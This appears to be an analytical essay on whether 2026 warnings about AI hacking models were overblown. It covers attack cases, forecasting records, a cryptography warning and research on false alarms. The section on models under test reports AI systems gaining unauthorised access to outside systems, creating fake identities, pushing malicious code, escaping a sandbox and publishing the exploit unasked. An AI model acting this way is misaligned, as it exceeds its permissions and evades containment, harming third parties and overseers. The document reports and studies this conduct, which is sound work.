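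The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a more recent case involving the same tool. Attackers got into the administration panels of 429 WordPress websites and took the records from four Ukrainian organisations. Both the AI tool and the damage are known, but Claude Code can run several different Claude models, and WordPress sites were a common target long before AI could help attackers. In Garrity's data for the first half of 2026, a third of exploited flaws were in WordPress and similar systems for managing websites.

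Other reports describe attackers' activity more than damage. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike, which documented activity against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. This activity may include attempts that did not lead to break-ins. India's national cyber agency warned in mid-October that AI agents were shortening the time attackers needed, which agrees with the Canadian assessment.

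Some criminals also use AI in ways that require no hacking skill and that tests of exploit building would not have predicted. Cimpanu's November bulletin describes criminals who email small game developers and threaten to copy their unreleased games with AI tools and publish the copies first unless the developers pay, usually hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Tracing an attack to a model

Investigators who examine a hacked server can see the attacker's requests and the commands that followed, but usually not who or what wrote them. In both successful attacks on GreyNoise's decoys, the server connected back to the attacker's machine and then paused for five seconds. The logs would look the same whether a person, Fable 5 or GLM-5.3 had written that exploit.

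The developer of a hosted model can see an attacker's requests but often can't tell whether the attack later succeeded. The published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic and OpenAI can document misuse of their own products in detail, while misuse of GLM-5.3 leaves a record only if attackers are careless. The named cases involve Claude, but because of this bias they aren't evidence that attackers prefer it.

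Counts of exploited flaws have a similar problem, because they depend on who compiles them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the flaws in its catalogue against its decoys. The US government's better-known catalogue included only 12 of those 61.

Even proof that an attacker used a certain model would not show how much the model mattered, because the attacker might have succeeded with an older one or with more time. To isolate the effect of one release, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. The publication of GLM-5.3's weights offers the best opportunity, since it happened at a fairly definite time and nobody can take the weights back. But simply comparing attacks before and after would attribute to GLM-5.3 the effects of everything else that changed in the autumn, including the PHP flaws that people had found with other models.

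A better comparison would start by testing models on newly published flaws. One group would contain flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, cannot. A second group would contain flaws that both can exploit. General changes, such as more active criminals or better detection, should affect both groups, while the release of GLM-5.3 should mainly affect the first. The estimate is then

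effect of the release = (change in attack rate, first group) − (change in attack rate, second group).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploited 10 of every 1,000 flaws in the first group before the release and 30 afterwards, while the rate in the second group rose from 20 to 30. The first rate rose by 20 per 1,000 and the second by 10, so the release would account for about 10 extra exploited flaws per 1,000.

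This method has weaknesses too. Attackers who get around Fable 5's safeguards would also raise the first group's rate, and defenders with Mythos 5 might lower it by repairing those flaws. At the usual rate of 1.4%, researchers would need roughly 1,600 flaws in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling, and more if they also compared rates before and after a date. The 126 Glasswing flaws are far too few. Still, this method has a comparison group, while the October figures come from surveys of caseloads and counts of attempts, which have none.

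### Attacks by models under test

Some harm involved no attacker. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents under test reached outside systems. In another case in July, AISI was evaluating Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

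These incidents support the claim that such models can attack real systems, but they do not confirm the main fear in April, that people would misuse them. Vetting users would not have helped, because the testers had permission to use the models and were trying to measure the danger. Delaying a release would not have helped either, because developers and their partners do much of this testing before release. The risk in these cases depends on how well the testers isolate the model from the internet and how quickly they notice when it gets out. Anthropic said it was changing its security and alignment work in response and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

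## What researchers and forecasters said before and after

People's dated statements about Mythos Preview from April are better evidence of how their views changed than their later memories, because they made them before they could know how the year would go. Few of these people wrote as regularly, or checked their own record as openly, as Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher whose newsletter, Interconnects, follows open-weight models. He criticised the alarm in April, concluded on 6 October that the alarm had been wrong, and partly retracted that conclusion on 30 October.

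### The week of the announcement

Two days after the announcement, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, went through Anthropic's 244-page system card and a 59-page report on alignment risk. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), he called the model a nightmare for computer security and thought it had arrived far ahead of schedule.

In the transcript *How scary is Claude Mythos*, Wiblin calls Mythos the first AI model that would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. One test particularly worried him. Testers had apparently asked the model to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. It did, and emailed the researcher to report its success. It then posted its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

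That day, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said the model would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about) for essentially all software. He added, "It would be chaos." Lambert (2026) quoted him in a 30 October post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers had the model in the spring, when maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws it had found. As far as anyone knows, attackers did not get it then, so neither prediction was tested directly.

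Lambert's first response, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, came out the same week. He accepted that the model's stated abilities were very strong, but he objected to some people's conclusion that governments should restrict open-weight models in general because one might eventually match Mythos Preview. He thought a country that imposed a general ban would lose its influence over the technology without stopping anyone else from building such models. He also disliked having to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

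He gave two practical reasons to expect limited damage. First, open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a company had working internally, a delay he called a "total blessing". Second, a model on this scale would be expensive to run. He guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He therefore expected better tools to reach powerful attackers but not teenagers.

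The delay was at the bottom of his range. Anthropic opened an early Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about six months later. His cost estimate, which he warned readers not to take as ground truth, was much too high for the open equivalent. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his figure. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten could just hold the model at one byte per parameter, and they would cost about $1,000 a day at his prices. Most teenagers still couldn't afford that, but many criminal groups could.

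Lambert also said he did not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into training Mythos Preview, or how much of the most important software people could repair during a few months of private access. The second uncertainty matters more for judging his argument, which depended partly on defenders using that time well.

### GPT-2 as an argument in 2026

In April, Lambert wrote, "We've been here before." People had called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and the alarm had passed both times. Reddit users made a cruder version of the same argument that month.

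Lambert immediately qualified his own version, noting that the fears about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical, especially those about biological weapons, whereas software was plainly open to attack. He called the cyber risk "far more tangible". He also acknowledged that image generators had already crossed a red line, since people could use open models to make sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. Of the three earlier alarms, two faded and one proved justified, so they are a poor basis for assuming that the next will fade.

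The GPT-2 precedent is also weaker than it sounds. The alarm of 2019 faded, but the abuses on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, mostly with later models, as Clark pointed out in 2024. GPT-2 is good evidence that a warning came too early, but using it to dismiss such warnings as empty ignores what happened after about 2022.

The larger difference is that GPT-2 produced articles that propagandists could already get cheaply, while a model that builds working exploits for modern browsers gives attackers something few people can make. Lambert made a similar point in April, writing that misinformation "had different bottlenecks", though he did not treat it as a problem for the comparison.

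A delay can also achieve more with a hacking model than with GPT-2, because maintainers can use the time to repair their software. Even if GPT-2's staged release achieved little, that is weak evidence about the value of Project Glasswing.

The comparison is most useful for estimating how soon competitors catch up. Students rebuilt GPT-2 about six months after its announcement, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Both cases suggest that a developer who withholds a model can expect a head start of months, but they don't show how much harm will follow when that head start ends.

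### Reactions to the June release

When Fable 5 came out in June, some commentators became less worried about the danger, but not always because of anything Fable 5 had done. The technology blog Techdirt had published its first article on the subject, *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), on 10 April. It filed the article under "yikes" and compared the situation to a glass of nitroglycerin. In a less alarmed post on Mythos from 15 June, Mike Masnick placed Anthropic's warning somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution (Masnick and Gellis, 2026). He had heard from people in the industry that the tool was "good and useful, but it's not magical".

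That is second-hand evidence about the capability claim, and it is consistent with the mixed reports from Glasswing's partners. It has little bearing on the harm claim, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension, and its classifiers were running throughout.

A more openly sceptical essay, *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, focused on Anthropic's finding that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code that had alarmed the government. It concludes that a task both Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5 can do is no sign of dangerous superintelligence. This is a good argument against the export-control order, though it covers only one easy exploit. The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might pose much less risk than many open models. That could well be true of Fable 5 with its classifiers on, but Anthropic could still be right about the model without them.

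In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, an essay of 1 July, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued for wide access to strong hacking models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He reasoned that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. He added that defenders also have more to gain, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means.

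Saxe's own precedent was social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. Attackers had been able to use AI for it for several years and had not completely changed how they worked. "The sky has not fallen," he wrote. This is fair evidence that criminals adopt new tools slowly, but weaker evidence about exploit building, because criminals were already good at deceiving people and needed less help with it.

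In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe still expected attackers to use open models to find unknown flaws in secret, build reliable exploits and run long romance scams with little human supervision. He thought they would mostly avoid closed models, whose developers watch for abuse, and prefer open ones that they could strip of safety training and retrain for attacks. His concern therefore shifted from the withheld system toward the one that anybody could download.

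Other writers that summer also accepted the danger but doubted that withholding models was the right response. On 29 June, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from better defences. CyberScoop's July opinion article *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argued that only the government could build the long-term defence the country needed. It also said that old predictions of AI-powered attacks "seem to be coming true", in the same month that Saxe published his remark about the sky.

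Axios reported that on 22 June leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Unlike most of the April warnings, this one gave a rough timeframe. Canada's assessment of attacks on its own networks that autumn supports the prediction that threats would accelerate. The change looks dramatic in some security firms' caseloads but not in others.

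### Lambert's summer

On 22 June, Lambert wrote about open models again in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026). He described GLM-5.2 as crossing a threshold he had been watching carefully. Z.ai had given it to paying subscribers on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order that took Fable 5 offline. Lambert suspected that Z.ai had hurried to take advantage of researchers' anger at Anthropic, whose latest model deliberately gave them worse help with AI research. He focused on how quickly open models were improving, and he had raised his estimate of what they could do.

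By August, Lambert was more troubled by the developers themselves. In *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026), he responded to the incidents in which models under test had attacked outside systems. He thought companies had strong incentives to keep growing and scaling, that this would bring new risks, and that neither they nor the federal government were well suited to such rapid change.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed testing failures like these on faulty test environments, which years-old standards would have prevented. He rejected the idea that the models had outsmarted the people testing them, and suggested that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. He may be right about the cause, but that would not make the models any less capable, since a badly sealed test environment matters only if the model is fairly good at hacking.

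### An open-weight Mythos in April

Lambert wrote in "The cyber risk discourse is broken" on 6 October that people had treated Mythos Preview as a new class of weapon that could destabilise society. "It seems like this was wrong," he wrote. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed.

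He went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought a leak would have caused a clear increase in attacks and been bad for society. But he expected it to look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

The evidence he had on 6 October could not support all of that. Among flaws that attackers first used in early 2026, the median time from publication to attack was 80 days, and GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for about half that time. A quiet month is evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but it isn't enough to tell a modest jump in attacks from a steeper trend, because the two look much the same in the first few weeks.

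Lambert's inference about April from September is also doubtful, because defenders had a head start by September. His inference is sound if their work prevented few attacks, but if it prevented many, September looked calm partly because Anthropic had not released the model in April. Anthropic's public ledger lists few fixes, which supports his inference, but it covers only about a tenth of the reported findings.

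Lambert also described his opponents as making a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cause unprecedented harm by crippling cyber infrastructure. Their claims were less testable than that, because Wiblin, Mowshowitz and Anthropic had set no date or threshold.

After the PHP and GitLab flaws, Lambert recorded a podcast with Florian Brand on 25 October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). They asked whether they had been wrong about open weights, what would change their minds, and why security experts were discussing the month's events so differently from AI experts. The episode's notes link to an exchange between Lambert and the policy writer Dean Ball about whether the leading AI companies were like the boy who cried wolf.

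Five days later, after what he called a "pretty consistent barrage" of feedback, he published his partial revision. Some critics had told him that nobody in the AI safety community had predicted a true disaster, so he checked. He cited Wiblin's sentence and Anthropic's warning that the consequences "could be severe" as examples of exaggeration, and described Mowshowitz's sentence as more reasonable.

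It is odd that Lambert ranked Mowshowitz above Anthropic, because Anthropic wrote "could", while Mowshowitz wrote that there would be chaos. Lambert may have preferred Mowshowitz because Mowshowitz described how the harm would come about, through a flood of unknown flaws, and something similar had happened in October. Lambert thought the chaos had so far mainly affected people who run large digital services, but that this could change.

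He still largely stood by his claim, but he was nervous about it and reminded readers that he was not a security expert. He mainly took back the word "fine". He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had soberly predicted a new period of instability. He thought "fine" was still accurate for readers who already expected trouble from AI, but that it gave everyone else too mild a picture of what was coming.

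He gave three reasons for not retreating further. He took the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working, because it meant people were dealing with the problem. He gave little weight to the Binance theft because hackers had been stealing from cryptocurrency companies for years. He also pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get the right people to visit the site, so finding the exploit was only one of several steps.

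The Firefox experiment supports both sides. Lambert is right that an attack has several stages, but a file-stealing exploit for a major browser is among the hardest stages to complete, and a freely available model had done it. The strain on responders is ambiguous too. Responders can be busy and still working well if they answer every call, but Sygnia had run out of capacity and started turning victims away the day before Lambert's post.

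His revision is better evidence of good habits than of a change in the risk from open weights. The events that prompted it had no established connection to GLM-5.3. Calif found one of the PHP flaws with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, and a human researcher reported the GitLab ones. He had put too much confidence in a quiet month and could easily have overreacted to an eventful one, but he revised his view only moderately and explained why.

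Mowshowitz did not treat the limited damage in October as a refutation. He compared it to Y2K, implying that the danger had been real and people had contained it. Anthropic's researchers took the arrival of GLM-5.3 as confirmation that the capability would spread. Each could fit October into what they already believed, partly because there was no agreement on how much damage counts as "fine", "chaos" or "severe". A more specific forecast would leave much less room for argument, such as that VulnCheck will record attackers using more than 400 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2027, double the figure for early 2026.

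### How typical these people were

All of these people chose to publish their views, and several write about AI for a living, so they may have stronger opinions than most researchers. Those who changed their minds quietly left no record. Lambert also had limited evidence that the safety community had expected a catastrophe. He relied on a few quotations and, as he put it, "my impression" from following the discussion online.

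A dozen public statements show which arguments persuaded particular people, but not whether the field as a whole became more or less worried. Measuring that would require surveying the same researchers in March, in July and again in the autumn, with separate questions about the model's capability, the expected harm, and trust in Anthropic. A content analysis could do something similar for published articles, by counting how often writers in each month called the danger real or exaggerated.

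### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Forecasting records are more systematic, and they show that most forecasters underestimated AI capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world affairs, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18.

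| What forecasters predicted | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

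Todd was more optimistic about the two tests than most of his forecasting panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

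This record should make people slower to dismiss a capability claim as hype, but it doesn't justify believing every claim of harm. Todd's examples are mostly about test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, which forecasters can measure. Most forecasters were right about wider effects, expecting little change in national output or employment by now.

At least one well-known forecast instead overestimated social harm. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots and then agents. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, but later said it had been smaller than he feared. He thought he was probably just wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. OpenAI had made much the same mistake about GPT-2 in 2019.

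Nardo concluded that forecasters who did well by extending trends in capability had no comparable method for politics or culture. Harm is also hard to forecast because it depends on what attackers want and how defenders respond. Predictions of harm are not always exaggerated. The Internet Watch Foundation correctly predicted a rapid rise in AI abuse imagery in 2024, and developers of image generators in 2022 did not foresee how serious that harm would be.

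Where people do underestimate capability and overestimate the harm it will cause, the two errors can hide each other. The chance of a serious harm is

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm, given the capability),

if nobody can cause the harm without the capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model will soon build browser exploits, and a 50% chance of severe damage if one does. Her forecast of harm is 20%. Now suppose the capability was certain to arrive and the true chance of severe damage was only 20%. Her forecast was right, but only because her two mistakes cancelled out.

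If the forecaster updates only her estimate of the model's capability when it arrives, her forecast jumps to 50%, which is far too high. If several quiet months follow, she may then wrongly decide that the model was never very capable. She should keep her new estimate of its capability and lower her estimate of how often that capability leads to severe damage. The GPT-2 evidence supported roughly this correction in 2019. For Mythos Preview, tests gave a good estimate of capability within months, but most forecasts of cyber harm were too vague to help estimate how often that capability would lead to severe damage.

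### The cryptography warning of December

In December, after a confusing week, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a warning about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The warning is an early test of whether people had become complacent.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic reported that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical and said it left today's encryption unaffected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that the US National Security Agency had announced no plans to drop ML-KEM, one of the affected methods.

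Two days later the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption because AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which it called "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint notice that found no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

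On Saturday 5 December the companies explained themselves in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. Each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were unrelated to Anthropic's result from Monday. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

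Outsiders can check even less of this than they could of the Mythos warning. The December statement includes no cryptographic fingerprints like those Anthropic published in April, and it does not name an algorithm. Johnson pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the findings completely break any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

The claim still has better support than most companies' claims about their own models. Two competitors reached similar conclusions separately, and the NSA, which has the expertise to check the mathematics, took the findings seriously enough to issue a public notice. The companies are also acting on their own warning by moving their switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That work is expensive, which suggests they are not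 only seeking attention. However, the companies consulted officials on "what to disclose and when", so the official notices and the joint statement are not fully independent of each other.

The public reaction was closer to panic than to complacency. People were already spreading rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, an open problem with large implications for encryption. Johnson wrote that, with so few facts available, people speculated that widely used encryption methods such as RSA were broken and that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that nobody's bank account was being drained and that "People don't need to hoard food."

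Investors reacted before they knew what the companies had found. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies did not say whether their findings affect it. On Saturday Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. These movements show that traders took the possibility seriously, but not how likely they thought it was. The record theft from Binance had also happened only five weeks earlier.

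The main objections were about who should look for flaws in the internet's cryptography and who should know about them. The Rupture Brief complained that two companies and the officials they consult were becoming the private owners of this information. Others wanted to stop American AI companies from doing the research at all. The companies replied that theirs were not the only laboratories. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

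The reception therefore gives no sign that earlier disputes over GPT-2 or Mythos had taught people to ignore AI companies. But the NSA was also issuing warnings, so it is impossible to tell how people would have responded to the companies alone. A few days of fear are also a poor measure of complacency about a problem that takes months or years to fix. Any complacency among organisations will show in 2027, when they have to decide whether to pay for new encryption even though nothing has visibly gone wrong.

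## What research on false alarms predicts about later warnings

The reaction to the cryptography warning is only one case, so it can't show whether earlier alarms make people complacent. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly by looking at storms. Some of their studies found that false alarms have this effect, and others did not.

### Laboratory experiments

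In a long series of experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they were about to get an electric shock. Each threat built up through three warnings, which gave people three minutes to protect themselves. False alarms affected their fear and their protective behaviour. In the chapter *It's Now or Never*, Breznitz notes that most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If people outside the laboratory also decide this early, a developer that has lost credibility may not win them back by adding detail later.

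In a more recent experiment, students played a game in which they managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20% (1,000/5,000). *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the results, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full account.

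A computer program advised the students to salt once the chance of frost reached 10% for some groups, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of the groups also saw the chance of frost. There were 18 frosts in all.

| Chance of frost at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Average expected cost per night, advice only | Average expected cost per night, advice and chance of frost |
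|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the forecasts least, as the false-alarm effect predicts. But their decisions cost only about 4% more than those of the other groups. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no detectable difference. Showing students the chance of frost saved about $59 a night and made them follow the advice more often. Students also followed the advice less when the program warned of frost only if the chance was at least 40%, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 frosts.

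The game also shows that a sensible policy can produce mostly false alarms. The 20% threshold was the best one for these costs, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false. Similarly, if the damage feared from a withheld AI system would be five times as bad as a delay, the developer should delay even when the chance of damage is only 20%, and will then look wrong four times out of five.

In an earlier version of the game, students who received poor forecasts in the first half did not regain their trust after the forecasts improved. This is limited evidence that GPT-2 did lasting harm to the credibility of AI warnings, because the students were judging a single forecaster and the later warning about Mythos Preview came from a different company.

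Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, report that false alarms cause people to ignore or delay responding to real ones in health care and in the monitoring of technical systems. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found in four laboratory experiments that people often ignored alarms that were frequently wrong, but did so much less when they could check whether a particular alarm was valid. This is an argument for giving outside testers early access to a withheld model, as Anthropic did with AISI.

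### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters have better field data than most, because they issue many warnings and record what follows. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area in the stated time. Researchers usually measure this with the false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings).

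Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so some other difference between the areas may explain the result.

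Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people in 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. In the study's model, a ratio 10 percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

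However, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Most respondents (58%) agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings after a false alarm, although 44% agreed that they would be more critical of them.

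Chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Lim and colleagues' published figures imply that a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher changes the odds of acting by between −3% and +15% in one pair of surveys, and between −6% and +13% in the other. Both ranges exclude the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

Each study has a weakness that could account for the difference. Trainor and colleagues had 804 respondents but only 17 counties, and everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio. Other differences between the counties, such as the strength of the tornado, could therefore have produced their result. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of less recent warnings, and they calculated each county's ratio from about 13 warnings on average. The ratio was 100% for 30% of their respondents, so the measure could be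 too rough to reveal a real effect.

Respondents to both the telephone and online surveys had little idea how often local warnings are wrong. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual ratio was above 50% in most areas. In the online surveys that asked for an estimate, the average answer was 39%, while the actual average was about 87%. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from responding to warnings if they hardly notice them. Perhaps people react to their experience without keeping count, but these misjudgments are also a reason to suspect that something else about the counties affected how people responded.

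Trainor and colleagues also found that the more people trusted their local forecasters, the rarer they thought false alarms were. When the researchers asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of those mentioned lies. People differ in similar ways over AI warnings. The GPT-2 warning in 2019 could look like an honest mistake to someone who trusted OpenAI and a publicity stunt to someone who didn't.

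False alarms probably reduce people's response to later warnings, but how much varies a great deal with the setting. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect, said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research "hints toward" it.

### Near misses and the year-2000 problem

A warning followed by no damage may have been a false alarm or a near miss, in which the danger was real and people escaped it by luck. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) notes that the public can find it hard to tell the two apart.

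Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have found that people often become less careful after a near miss. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a space mission nearly as highly when the mission had escaped failure by luck as when it had simply succeeded. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although the stated chance of damage was the same. In later work on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss can also make people more careful if it clearly shows how bad the damage could have been.

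Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement, which may have been a near miss. If Anthropic was right about the model, the public was safe mainly because those users had no interest in attacking anyone, and the episode is no more reassuring than the rover's earlier luck.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. People have argued that this happened with the year-2000 problem. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s, experts warned that this might disrupt banks, power supplies and transport. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the new year brought mostly minor failures.

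Many who worked on Y2K repairs believe they prevented a disaster. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point to schools, small businesses and whole countries that did much less and also had few problems. They add that many organisations started their 2000 financial year in 1999, which should have caused many early failures. Defenders reply that those who prepared less also depended less on old software, or benefited from fixes their suppliers had made for everyone.

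The sceptics are right to look at people who didn't prepare, and their evidence makes it likely that some of the money was wasted. It is weaker evidence about the big banks, which had the most complicated old systems and nearly all repaired them. Hunt's argument about abandoned websites in October 2026 has the same strength and limitation.

### How far a quiet half-year should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision that a quiet period justifies. Let D mean that a model is as dangerous as its developer claimed, and let Q mean that half a year passes after release without visible harm. Then

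P(D | Q) = P(Q | D) × P(D) / [P(Q | D) × P(D) + P(Q | not D) × P(not D)].

P(D) is a researcher's belief before the release that the model is dangerous, and P(D | Q) is the belief she should hold after the quiet half-year. P(Q | D) is the chance of a quiet half-year if the model is dangerous, and P(Q | not D) is the chance if it is not.

The numbers that follow are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. The researcher starts at 50%. She gives a quiet half-year a probability of 0.98 if the model is not as dangerous as claimed, which leaves a small chance that people blame it for some unrelated harm. If the model is dangerous and the developer released it without safeguards, quiet would be surprising, so she gives it a probability of 0.2. Her belief should then fall to

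0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

If the developer instead gave defenders a head start and released the model with safeguards, a dangerous model could easily cause no visible harm for six months. With a probability of 0.7, her belief should fall only to

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42.

The same six months without a disaster therefore justify lowering the estimate by 33 points if the release was unprotected, but by only 8 if it had safeguards. A researcher who drops to 17% because Fable 5 has been on sale that long without a disaster is treating a safeguarded release as an unprotected one.

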